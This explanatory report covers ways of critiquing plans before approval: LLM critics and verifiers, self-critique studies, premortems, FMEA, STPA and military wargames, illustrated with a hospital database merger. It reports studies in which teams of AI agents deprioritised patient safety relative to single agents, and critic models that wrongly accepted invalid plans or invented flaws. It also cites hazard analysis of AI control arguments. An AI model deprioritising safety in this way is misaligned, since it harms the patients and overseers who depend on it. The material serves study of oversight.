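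As written, the plan sends its irreversible messages before anyone has used the merged calendar. The manager could ask for a version that hides duplicates instead of deleting them and holds the messages back for a week while receptionists check the new appointments. The clinics would keep using the old databases during that week, and staff would have to copy the week's changes across afterwards. She can weigh that extra work against the chance that the receptionists find a mistake while it is still easy to correct.

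## Language models as critics of plans

A critic identifies flaws in a plan. For example, the hospital's plan sends its messages before anyone has used the merged calendar. A verifier accepts or rejects a plan by a fixed test, such as whether a backup comes before every deletion. A predictor forecasts what would happen if the plan were carried out, for example that 480 patients would phone on Monday.

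One language model can do all three jobs, but it may do one well and another badly. A predictor could forecast Monday's calls accurately and still overlook that failed-delivery notices go to a mailbox nobody reads. When a critic names a flaw, the manager can fix it, but a rejection without a reason leaves her to find the flaw herself.

### When checking is easier than planning

Many people expect language models to be better at checking plans than at writing them, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In graph colouring, for example, the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. With 20 points and three colours there are about 3.5 billion possible colourings, but checking one only requires looking at each connection.

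Checking a formal plan is similarly easy. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes the standard program, VAL, which checks that each action's preconditions hold when the action is reached and that the final state meets the goal. If the plan is invalid, VAL identifies the first action whose preconditions fail.

This works only if someone has described the problem correctly. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that formal descriptions written by language models usually had valid syntax, but only 24.8–34.2% had the right meaning on one benchmark. Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, adds that a verifier defines correctness only within its "declared contract", which may be incomplete, for example if someone left out the hospital's allergy notes.

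### Finding what a plan leaves out

Checking loses most of its advantage when the flaw is an omission. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reviewer can question a wrong item on the page, but finding a missing one requires working out what a complete list would contain, which is the original task again.

In tests, models detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as omitted ones. In one comparison, models flagged lists with extra items 30 percentage points more often than correct lists. They flagged lists with omissions only 9 points more often than correct lists, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of these models were small and answered without extended reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 could list items almost as well as it judged them when a short rule defined the list. Reasoning did not improve its ability to write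 tests for computer programs from a prose description. A hospital plan is more like the program-testing task than the short-rule task.

Models miss omissions even when they are given the original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a poem and a copy with some lines removed. Three models scored about 99.5 out of 100 at finding inserted lines, but 30 to 74 at finding missing ones. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and would stand out in a poem. But marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores considerably, which suggests that the models missed lines because a gap contains nothing to attend to.

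### The dispute over self-critique

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write plans for Blocksworld, a standard planning test that involves stacking blocks. GPT-4 then critiqued and revised each plan until it judged the plan correct or reached 15 rounds. Its success rate was 40% without critique, 55% with its own critique and 88% when VAL, a plan-validation program, checked the plans instead. Valmeekam and colleagues note that the rise to 55% may come partly from having more attempts.

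*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) added three tasks: graph colouring, an arithmetic puzzle called Game of 24, and Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with misleading names. Self-critique made the results worse on all three. But *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reported large gains from self-critique with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows the share of problems solved.

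| Study and task | No critique | Self-critique | Sound external checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stechly and colleagues: Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| Bohnet and colleagues: Blocksworld | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Logistics (deliveries) | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
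| Mini-Grid (rooms and keys) | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |

As a checker, GPT-4 both rejected correct answers and accepted invalid ones. In graph colouring it rejected 113 of 118 correct answers, often citing connections that did not exist, so the loop threw away good solutions. In Blocksworld, false acceptance was the more serious problem. Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 had accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans that came out of the loop. In a separate test by Stechly and colleagues, it accepted only 64 of 345 invalid plans. The first rate is probably higher because the loop stops as soon as the model accepts a plan, so most of the invalid plans that come out are ones the model wrongly accepted.

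The prompt explains much of the disagreement. Bohnet and colleagues gave the model the formal rules and told it to look up each action's preconditions, check whether they hold, and write out the resulting state. This is close to what VAL does. On a larger set of Blocksworld problems, self-critique with this prompt raised success from 55.7% to 79.5%. When the prompt only asked the model to evaluate the plan carefully and reason step by step, success rose from 56.1% to 57.5%.

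The gains depended on the prompts as well as the newer model. When Bohnet and colleagues reran the older prompts in ordinary English with Gemini 1.5 Pro, self-critique raised success only from 18.5% to 19.2%. With prompts that used formal notation and step-by-step reasoning, self-critique raised success from 39.2% to 65.0%. Even with the best prompts, the most common error was still wrongly accepting a plan.

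Self-critique can therefore work when a model can follow a verifier's procedure. A critic could follow the rules of the hospital's database in this way, but there are no such rules for how patients and receptionists behave.

Checking an action's result can be hard even after the action has run, and a critic working before approval has no observed result to check. In *As Expected?* (2026), Qwen3.6-Flash compared the expected result of an action with the observed one. It was right in 202 of 232 easy cases but only 44 of 68 hard ones, where it had to interpret how objects or their relations had changed.

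### Critics trained to find flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to write critiques that help people find flaws in summaries of short texts. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. The models were better at telling that an answer was flawed than at naming the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink as models grew, which suggests that models can detect some flaws without stating them. A manager could therefore ask a critic model for both a list of flaws and the probability that the plan has a serious one. If the probability is high but the list is empty, the manager would have a reason to look further.

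*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find bugs in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded what they had done. Contractors then ranked critiques of that code, and the training rewarded the kinds of critique they preferred. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

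CriticGPT also invented bugs. Longer critiques caught more real problems but contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, mainly because they deleted some of its comments.

Newer results show that a critic's performance depends heavily on the kind of flaw. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested models that check AI-written medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. They paired each note containing a single known error with a correct version of the same note. Eight versions of the checker scored the flawed note lower 79–94% of the time when the error was added or altered information, but only 50–63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%.

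In practice, a checker is given only one note. The best version that gave a score flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of correct notes, a difference that could be due to chance. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness, the checkers flagged 40–42% of notes with an omission and 32% of correct notes, so they found more omissions mainly because they flagged more notes overall. Rewording the prompt and taking a vote of eight answers did not solve the problem.

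Doctors may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-written messages caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors. That was a different task, so the comparison is rough.

### Checklists, specialist critics and debate

Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing "Is anything missing?" with many small questions. The model first lists the facts in the transcript, then checks whether each one appears in the note. With extended reasoning, one prompt that did this flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of correct notes. Without it, the same prompt flagged 23% and 22%, so its flags barely distinguished the two groups. A slower version with separate steps flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, and it named the missing fact each time.

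The list has to be good. A list with about 62 facts per consultation, many of them trivial, led the checker to flag 98.7% of correct notes. The hospital has no transcript showing what a complete plan should contain, so the manager would have to build the list from other sources, such as the database's record of which tables link to a patient, the receptionists' duties, and problems in earlier mergers. Engineers' hazard checklists serve a similar purpose.

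Another approach is to give each critic one concern. Stechly and colleagues suggest a collection of partial critics, each judging a plan by criteria it can check, with the plan passing only if all of them agree. For the hospital, four such critics might produce this invented critique:

| Concern | Objection | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient identity | Saturday's rule could treat two people with the same name and date of birth as one | List the matches with different addresses |
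| Linked data | No step moves allergy notes before the deletions | Merge a copy and compare the notes |
| Communication | Nobody is assigned to follow up failed messages | Ask who reads the delivery notices |
| Security | The new database would be open to the internet | Look up the server's network settings |

Each objection describes a problem and a way to test for it, which is more useful than "the merger carries data risks". If the network settings show that the server accepts only internal connections, the fourth objection is false, and the manager has spent a few minutes checking it. If the critics had raised 50 false objections like it, she might have stopped checking before she reached the valid ones.

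In a debate, one model argues for the plan, another argues against it, and a person or a third model judges. Debate is meant to let the judge follow an argument about a flaw they would not have found alone. For example, if one model claims that a plan to merge patient records would delete a living patient's record, the other has to show which rule prevents it.

McAleese and colleagues note that debate has helped people judge answers more accurately, but that most of the experiments showing this used multiple-choice questions about short stories the judges had not read. A disputed point about a story can be checked in its text, but a plan's text can't establish how patients will behave. Debate also doesn't expose a flaw that neither model raises, which is more likely to happen if the models share blind spots.

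### Mutual review and a named safety lead

Dividing criticism among several agents can leave none of them responsible for the whole plan. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found this problem in teams of AI agents that built software. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them.

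A single agent usually favoured safety more than a team of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the single agent's program caught 59 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team's did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a model's gap on one task is a poor guide to its gap on another.

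Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They had programmers review one another's work, assigned separate reviewers, and had the manager review everything. In other versions, they told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these changes reliably helped, even though the programmers could not finish until a reviewer approved their work.

Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. The most reliable approach combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. In the sepsis task, averaged over the models, the lead alone raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points, the specification alone by 15, and both together by 32.

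The agents' records show that teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, so they discovered fewer harmful results, and that they were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. These differences may help explain the gap between teams and single agents. They statistically accounted for 84% of it in the sepsis task but much less in the news task. All the agents were Claude models. They were building software, so the study did not test review before approval.

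The same problem could easily arise with the four specialist critics in the hospital example. One could approve the messages and another the calendar, while none of them checks whether the reception desk can handle the calls both will cause. The manager should make one assessor responsible for the whole plan, with the authority to demand changes to any part of it.

### What a clean critique proves

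A critique that finds no flaws is informative only to the extent that the critic has reliably caught known flaws. The table shows how likely a serious omission would still be after such a critique, assuming that 20% of plans like the hospital's have one and that critics perform as well on plans as Fox and colleagues' checkers did on medical notes.

| Critic | Omissions caught | False alarms | Chance of an omission after a clean critique |
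|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple scoring checker | 8.3% | 6.5% | 19.7% |
| List the facts, then check each | 36.9% | 6.2% | 14.4% |
| Invented strong critic | 90% | 10% | 2.7% |

When the first critic finds no errors in a plan, that is almost worthless as evidence that the plan is sound. VAL can prove that a formal plan reaches its goal under the stated rules, but not that the rules are complete.

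The manager can estimate a critic's miss rate by planting flaws in copies of the plan, for example by deleting the backup step from one. Suppose the critic finds six real flaws and four of ten planted ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the plan has about 15 real flaws, and the critic missed about nine of them.

Planted flaws and a planner's real flaws may not be equally easy to find. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" in models' reasoning about school maths problems. DeepSeek-R1 models still gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases, without correcting the mistake in their reasoning. When a model made its own mistake, its final answer was right at most 11% of the time. This may be partly because models make their own mistakes on harder problems. But if a planner's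 real flaws are also harder to find than planted ones, more than nine would remain in the hospital's plan.

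## Premortems, failure mode analysis and systems-theoretic hazard analysis

A critic who just reads the hospital's plan will raise whatever problems come to mind. Project teams and engineers use more structured procedures to search for problems. In a premortem, a team assumes that the plan has failed and explains why. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways each step could go wrong and scores them. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses people want to avoid and looks for instructions that could cause those losses even if every part of the system works.

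### Premortems

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes the procedure in five steps:

1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Everyone independently writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. They take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete.
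5. The project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein explains that this helps because people often keep their doubts to themselves during planning. In one session, someone who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that a program would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

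In the hospital example, the manager might ask a receptionist and a database administrator to imagine that it is Tuesday and the merger was a disaster, and to write down why. The receptionist writes that half the reception staff were on holiday on Monday. The administrator writes that nobody had tested a backup since the hospital replaced its server. Neither fact is in the plan, so a critic could not find them by reading it more carefully.

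In an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989, people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. As *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, points out, the experiment measured only the number of reasons. Nobody assessed their quality, so the additional reasons could all have been wrong. The result therefore does not support the popular claim that premortems make people 30% better at identifying why plans fail. Klein's article cites the experiment when it says that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

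Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the full procedure in 2010. According to the same review, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. After the students proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who assessed a plan for changing passwords after a security breach. In a second experiment with 43 students, group and individual premortems had about the same effect.

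Lower confidence in a plan is an improvement only if people were too confident in it. A procedure that made people doubt good and bad plans equally would produce the same drop in confidence.

*How to Catch a Black Swan* provides better evidence, because it compares the risks that teams found. According to the review, the experiment put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to assess a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The plan came from a real case, so the researchers knew which serious problems the original planners had missed. Teams that used a premortem identified more of those problems than teams that brainstormed. A panel of experts, who did not know which method each team had used, also judged more of the premortem teams' risks to be both creative and plausible. These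 results are encouraging, but they come from only one plan and about 20 teams.

Some evidence also suggests that premortems improve performance. In one study, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises. They committed fewer fouls with premortems than with the standard military method of evaluating plans, and took no longer.

A premortem can identify a problem without leading anyone to fix it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams who named an average of 17.8 reasons why their video games might fail. Excessive complexity was a common reason, yet few teams scaled back their designs. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) offers a possible explanation from four studies in which 2,345 people made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. People who did premortems were less overconfident,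 but they blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and did no more than other participants to improve their results.

These participants were considering their own performance, so a team reviewing someone else's plan may behave differently. Still, the hospital's manager should ask how each reason would change the plan. For example, "Too many receptionists were ill" only describes bad luck unless she arranges replacements.

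### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA is more systematic. A team with varied expertise maps a process step by step and lists how each step could fail, why, and with what effect. The team then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on severity, occurrence (how likely it is) and detection (how hard it is to notice). It multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number" and addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

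Here are three failures the hospital's team might list, with invented scores:

| Step | Possible failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday: copy the databases | One database puts the day before the month and the other does the opposite, so birth dates no longer match | 6 | 3 | 2 | 36 |
| Saturday: delete duplicates | The software mistakes two people for one and deletes a cancer patient's record | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
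| Sunday: send appointments | Some messages give the wrong clinic entrance | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |

The first failure shows the advantage of going through every step. In a premortem, people would probably think of the deletions and the phones, but they might not mention the copying.

The other two show a flaw in the scoring. Deleting a cancer patient's record scores 54, so the team would deal with it after the wrong entrance, which scores 64. If someone rated the deletion 4 for detection instead of 3, it would score 72 and move to the top.

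The problem is that the scores are only ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. The hospital could renumber its two worst categories from 9 and 10 to 20 and 21 without changing their order, and the deletion would then score 120. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes further problems. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the product when severity is 3 and the other scores are 8 and 8, but only 24 when severity is 8 and the other scores are 3 and 8, although both products start at 192. A product of 60 can come from 24 different combinations, which may involve very different risks.

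Multiplying does make sense for real probabilities. If there is a 2% chance that the merge deletes a cancer patient's record and a 10% chance that nobody then notices in time, the chance that a patient misses treatment this way is 0.2%. Without such estimates, the manager could at least review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10 before looking at the multiplied ratings.

### Different teams find different failures

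Shebl and colleagues studied two FMEA teams from separate hospitals in the same English NHS trust. Both teams analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They divided the process into similar steps, and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. They also scored the failures so differently that they would have set different priorities.

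The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. One team's list contained 17 of the other's 50 failures, or about a third. If the teams worked independently and every failure was equally easy to find, each team found about a third of all the failures, so the total would be 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147. The two lists together contained 83, which means both teams missed about 64. The real total could be higher, since both teams probably found the obvious failures, or lower, since the hospitals may have differed and the teams may have described the same failure in different words.

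As another check, the teams' lists were compared with incident reports. Staff had reported 22 relevant incidents over three years, and the teams had anticipated the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem. A consultant who read the results noticed that the teams had not listed a failure to check for allergies. Language models are also worse at noticing omissions than errors, and the hospital's missing allergy note is an omission.

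The teams generally expected failures at least once a month, while the people who reported similar incidents expected them about once a year. The teams may not have been too pessimistic, because staff don't report everything that goes wrong.

Shebl and colleagues recommend that teams use information besides their own experience, and software can help with this. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews programs that extract types of failure from repair records. For some of these programs, more than 80% of the items they extracted were correct. The hospital's manager could have a model do the same with reports from earlier database mergers and give the list to the team.

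### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STPA to analyze accidents that do not begin with a broken part. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, explains that many modern safety problems come from unsafe interactions between components that work correctly. For the hospital, the analysis has four steps.

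1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is that a patient comes to harm because her treatment is late or wrong. A hazard is that she has an unsuitable appointment and can't change it.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who directs what and what information comes back. Suppose an AI agent carries out the plan. The manager authorises it, it controls the messaging service, and the messages direct patients. The agent receives delivery notices, but nobody tells it how long the phone queue is.
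3. Look for unsafe control actions, which are instructions that could lead to a hazard in some circumstances.
4. Work out the causal scenarios, meaning why someone or something would give each unsafe instruction, or why a safe one might not have its intended effect.

The third step asks about four types of problem for every instruction. For "send the appointment messages", the answers might be:

| Type | Example |
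|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A patient whose record was deleted gets no message |
| Given when unsafe | The agent messages all 6,000 patients when the desk can't handle their calls |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Messages go out before staff have checked the calendar |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent stops halfway, leaving 3,000 patients with out-of-date appointments |

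In the second example, the phones can jam even when every part works. The service delivers each message, patients read them, and the receptionists answer calls at their usual speed. The causal scenario is that the plan tells the agent to send every message at once, and the agent has no information that would make it stop. One remedy is to send the messages in batches and release the next batch only when few callers are waiting.

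An FMEA team could also find this problem if someone thought to list "too many patients call" as a failure. But the team would be looking for ways each step can fail, and the message step has succeeded. The premortem team found the problem with the receptionists' holidays by asking the receptionist, whereas nothing in the STPA control structure would lead an analyst to ask about holidays.

STPA takes a lot of work. If five people or systems each give three kinds of instruction, step three alone involves 60 questions. The method also doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so the manager still needs a forecast to decide which ones matter most.

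Evidence that STPA finds more than other methods is limited. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a published safety argument for controlling an advanced AI system and concluded that it can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. This supports using some structured method but doesn't show that STPA is better than FMEA. Two FMEA teams already produced very different lists, so a fair comparison would need several teams for each method to distinguish differences between methods from differences between teams.

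### Language models as hazard analysts

Much of this work is repetitive, so researchers have begun to give it to language models. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) argues that this could reduce the burden on safety engineers and make their analyses more consistent.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that stops a model from skipping questions. The model first describes the losses, the hazards and the control structure in its own words. The software then creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, instruction and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. However, the software can create entries only for controllers the model has listed. If the model leaves out a hospital's receptionists, for example, the analysis will look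 complete without mentioning them.

Models from five companies listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. A long list may be thorough, but someone has to check it. Tetteh and colleagues warn that such tools may cite safety standards that don't exist or write requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Adding 21 principles against such errors to a model's instructions raised its average safety score by about 80% on 20 adversarial tests. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference.

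Tetteh and colleagues also had models analyse the tool itself, to see whether its safety principles would emerge from the analysis. A pair of stronger models recovered 26 of the 29 principles, and a weaker pair recovered 15. Software counted a principle as recovered if certain words appeared, so the figures show only that the models raised a topic, not that they analysed it correctly. An earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with fixed settings.

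Matching entries by meaning instead of by shared words raised the measured agreement between two models' analyses by 43–61 percentage points. The overlap between the antibiotic teams' lists may also depend on how similar two entries must be to count as the same failure.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including GPT-5.5, with professional engineers. Its benchmark contains 3,000 cases from the car industry, all involving a car that produces driving force when it shouldn't. For each traffic situation, the models had to describe what could happen and who was at risk, then rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs and whether people could avoid the harm. An official table converts these ratings into a safety class.

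The models nearly always identified the people at risk, scoring at least 0.93 out of 1 in 16 of 18 tests. But when they explained how the malfunction would lead to harm, their best score for matching the engineers' account was only 0.20. A common error was leaving out a crucial detail of the situation. Wu and colleagues describe the models' accounts as often plausible, which makes such errors harder for an approver to notice.

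The models were also poor at rating risks. The best one scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare and common safety classes equal weight. Asking models to write out their reasoning often made the ratings worse. Of the cases that engineers had placed in classes A to C, the models rated 15% as needing no special safety measures without written reasoning and 41% with it. By comparison, the two engineers who reviewed each case agreed on about 90% of the annotations before they discussed their differences.

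Every case names the malfunction in advance, so the benchmark doesn't test whether models would discover it. In the hospital example, this would be like telling a model that the merger deletes an allergy note and asking how serious that is.

Specialised training may help models rate risks. In *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025), a general-purpose model was less accurate than human experts at a preliminary analysis of security risks, but a model trained further on a small set of examples outperformed six of the seven experts.

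People and models may also find different problems. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) compares them at finding faults that make software hard to use. Human inspectors found 57% of the known faults and Gemini found 43%. Together they found 84%, more than the 75% or so expected if their successes had been independent. The inspectors' reports were correct 92% of the time, compared with 83% for Gemini's. Looking for design faults is only loosely similar to analysing a plan, but the result supports having a person and a model each list the problems before either sees the other's list.

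### Plans written by an AI system

None of these studies measured how many flaws premortems, FMEA or STPA catch in plans written by AI. Some of the reasons to expect these methods to work may not apply to such plans.

Premortems help partly because they make it easier for people to voice doubts about a project they have worked on. If an AI system wrote the plan overnight, nobody has been holding back doubts about it. Staff might criticise it more freely than a colleague's plan, but they would first have to understand it. A language model could produce 200 reasons for failure in a few minutes, so a 30% increase in the number of reasons would do little to help a manager, who needs to know which reasons are right.

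FMEA depends on knowing how a process has failed before, but an AI system can propose a process that nobody has tried. For STPA, the control structure has to include the agent that will carry out the plan, what it can observe and who can stop it. Revisions are a practical problem for both methods. An AI planner can rewrite its plan in minutes, and a team that needed several meetings to analyse the first version may not repeat the work for the fifth.

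Researchers could test all three procedures by planting different kinds of flaw in AI-written plans, such as a wrong date format, a missing backup and a harmful interaction between steps that each work on their own. Several teams would use each procedure, while others would only read the plans for the same amount of time. The researchers should count the flaws and false alarms each team reports, and check whether the teams fix the flaws they find, since the game developers identified many problems and still changed little.

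## Red teams and wargames in military and intelligence planning

Military planners have to assume that an enemy will try to make their plan fail, whereas the hospital's patients may jam the phones without meaning to harm the merger. Planners therefore have people argue or act against a plan before the commander approves it.

A devil's advocate argues against a plan whether or not she believes the objections. A textbook from Macmillan distinguishes this from dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a different plan. A red team looks for ways to defeat a plan from an opponent's point of view, and it should not include the people who wrote the plan. A wargame is a simulated conflict in which the players' decisions determine what happens next. One side ("Blue") carries out the plan, another ("Red") opposes it, and umpires or a computer work out the results. Unlike a premortem team,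 which can assume that the plan failed, Red has to make it fail with the forces it has.

### Playing out a course of action

Joint Publication 5-0, the US joint doctrine on planning, calls each alternative plan a course of action. Planners first drop any that could not achieve the mission, that need forces they don't have, or whose drawbacks would outweigh the benefits. They then wargame each remaining plan against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous responses. Every turn consists of an action, the enemy's reaction and a counteraction.

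In a hypothetical example, 40 trucks must bring supplies to a besieged town by noon. Under the first course of action, they cross the north bridge.

- Action: the trucks leave at midnight and should reach the bridge at 3:00.
- Reaction: the officer playing the enemy destroys the bridge at 2:00.
- Counteraction: engineers build a temporary bridge. They were at the back of the column, so they start at 3:30 and finish at 9:30. The trucks reach the town two hours later, at 11:30.

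A recorder notes that putting the engineers at the front would save half an hour. The recorder also notes that the detour by the south bridge takes eight hours, so the commander has until 4:00 to choose it. The staff then play the second course of action, which uses the south bridge from the start. Enemy artillery destroys eight trucks, and the other 32 arrive at 9:00.

Finally, the staff compare the two on criteria such as speed and losses. They should choose the criteria before the game. Otherwise, officers who already prefer the south bridge could decide afterwards that speed matters most.

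A receptionist could play the hospital's patients in the same way. The manager announces that 6,000 messages have gone out, the receptionist describes what patients do next, and the manager has to respond with the staff she would have on Monday.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

A wargame can expose a weakness even if no one accepts the result. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, which U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted. It combined computer simulations with live exercises, involved more than 13,500 service members, and cost $250 million according to the National Security Archive (2024). The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", its concept for winning wars quickly.

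The game was set in 2007. Blue was an American force, and Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played Red's commander, whose government had lost control of him. His report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), explains why he attacked first. Blue had issued an ultimatum that expired on 27 July and had rejected his attempts to negotiate. On 26 July he rehearsed an air attack with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, and Blue did not react. When more Blue amphibious ships came through the straits, he concluded that war was certain and struck the fleet with missiles launched from the surface and the air.

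Van Riper's forces had avoided radio signals that Blue could intercept. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages, and airfield towers directed aircraft with flashing lights. Van Riper wrote that small boats had minimal effects, although popular accounts often credit swarms of them with sinking the fleet.

A retired naval officer who assessed the simulated hits judged that Blue had lost several major warships and four amphibious ships. The controllers ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, they based this ruling on the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue. Staff later found that a fault in the simulation had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. Disregarding every hit by such a missile saved only one ship.

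General William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, confirmed at a Pentagon briefing that Red had sunk the fleet, but he blamed the set-up (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). Ships in the live exercise had to keep to training lanes near the coast. The simulation copied their positions, which put the fleet within sight of the shore, although the navy would normally stay beyond the horizon. Controllers had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defence systems because these were firing at commercial traffic.

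If Kernan is right, the sinking is weak evidence that a real fleet would have suffered the same losses. But one of Van Riper's findings doesn't depend on where the ships were. Blue had noted in its intelligence summary that Red seemed to be training for simultaneous missile strikes on an important American ship, and Blue was still unprepared.

Restoring the fleet was reasonable in itself. Thousands of troops were waiting to take part, and the large transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. Ending the game would have left the rest of the plan untested. What the controllers did afterwards is harder to defend as a test:

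- From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders to Red's chief of staff directly, bypassing Van Riper.
- Controllers had Red's air defence units switch on their radars so that Blue could find and attack them. They planned to switch off any that survived.
- They refused Van Riper's request to use chemical weapons. Kernan explained that Blue would have waited for the chemicals to clear, and the schedule left no time for that.
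- When Blue couldn't gather enough force to take four islands, they scripted Red's surrender on two of them.
- When Blue couldn't find Red's commander, they scripted his location every day until his planned death on 9 August.

The rules also favoured Blue's equipment. Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors than would have existed even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

Van Riper concluded that the controllers had scripted a Blue victory, and that the game could count only as training. Kernan replied that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise, and that the command "did not preconceive anything". Yet Kernan also said of one raid that winning or losing mattered less than how quickly the commander could plan it, and that his staff had forced the situation to test this. A game with a scripted enemy can measure how fast a headquarters plans, but not whether the plan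 would defeat an enemy who is free to choose its own actions.

Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. He attributed the delay in the other two to missing tools and unfinished methods, not to the lost fleet, and still expected one of the two to become doctrine. Van Riper's report stayed secret until 2024, when the Pentagon released part of it in response to a request made eleven years earlier.

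An approver can make such a dispute less likely by writing down, before the game, which results would make her change the plan. If the umpires restart the game, she can also keep the first result on record with the reasons for setting it aside. The umpires shouldn't work for the people whose plan is being tested, as they did in this case.

### Assigned and sincere objectors

According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. The comparison group usually received only an expert's recommendation. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry had improved group performance compared with expert-based approaches without conflict.

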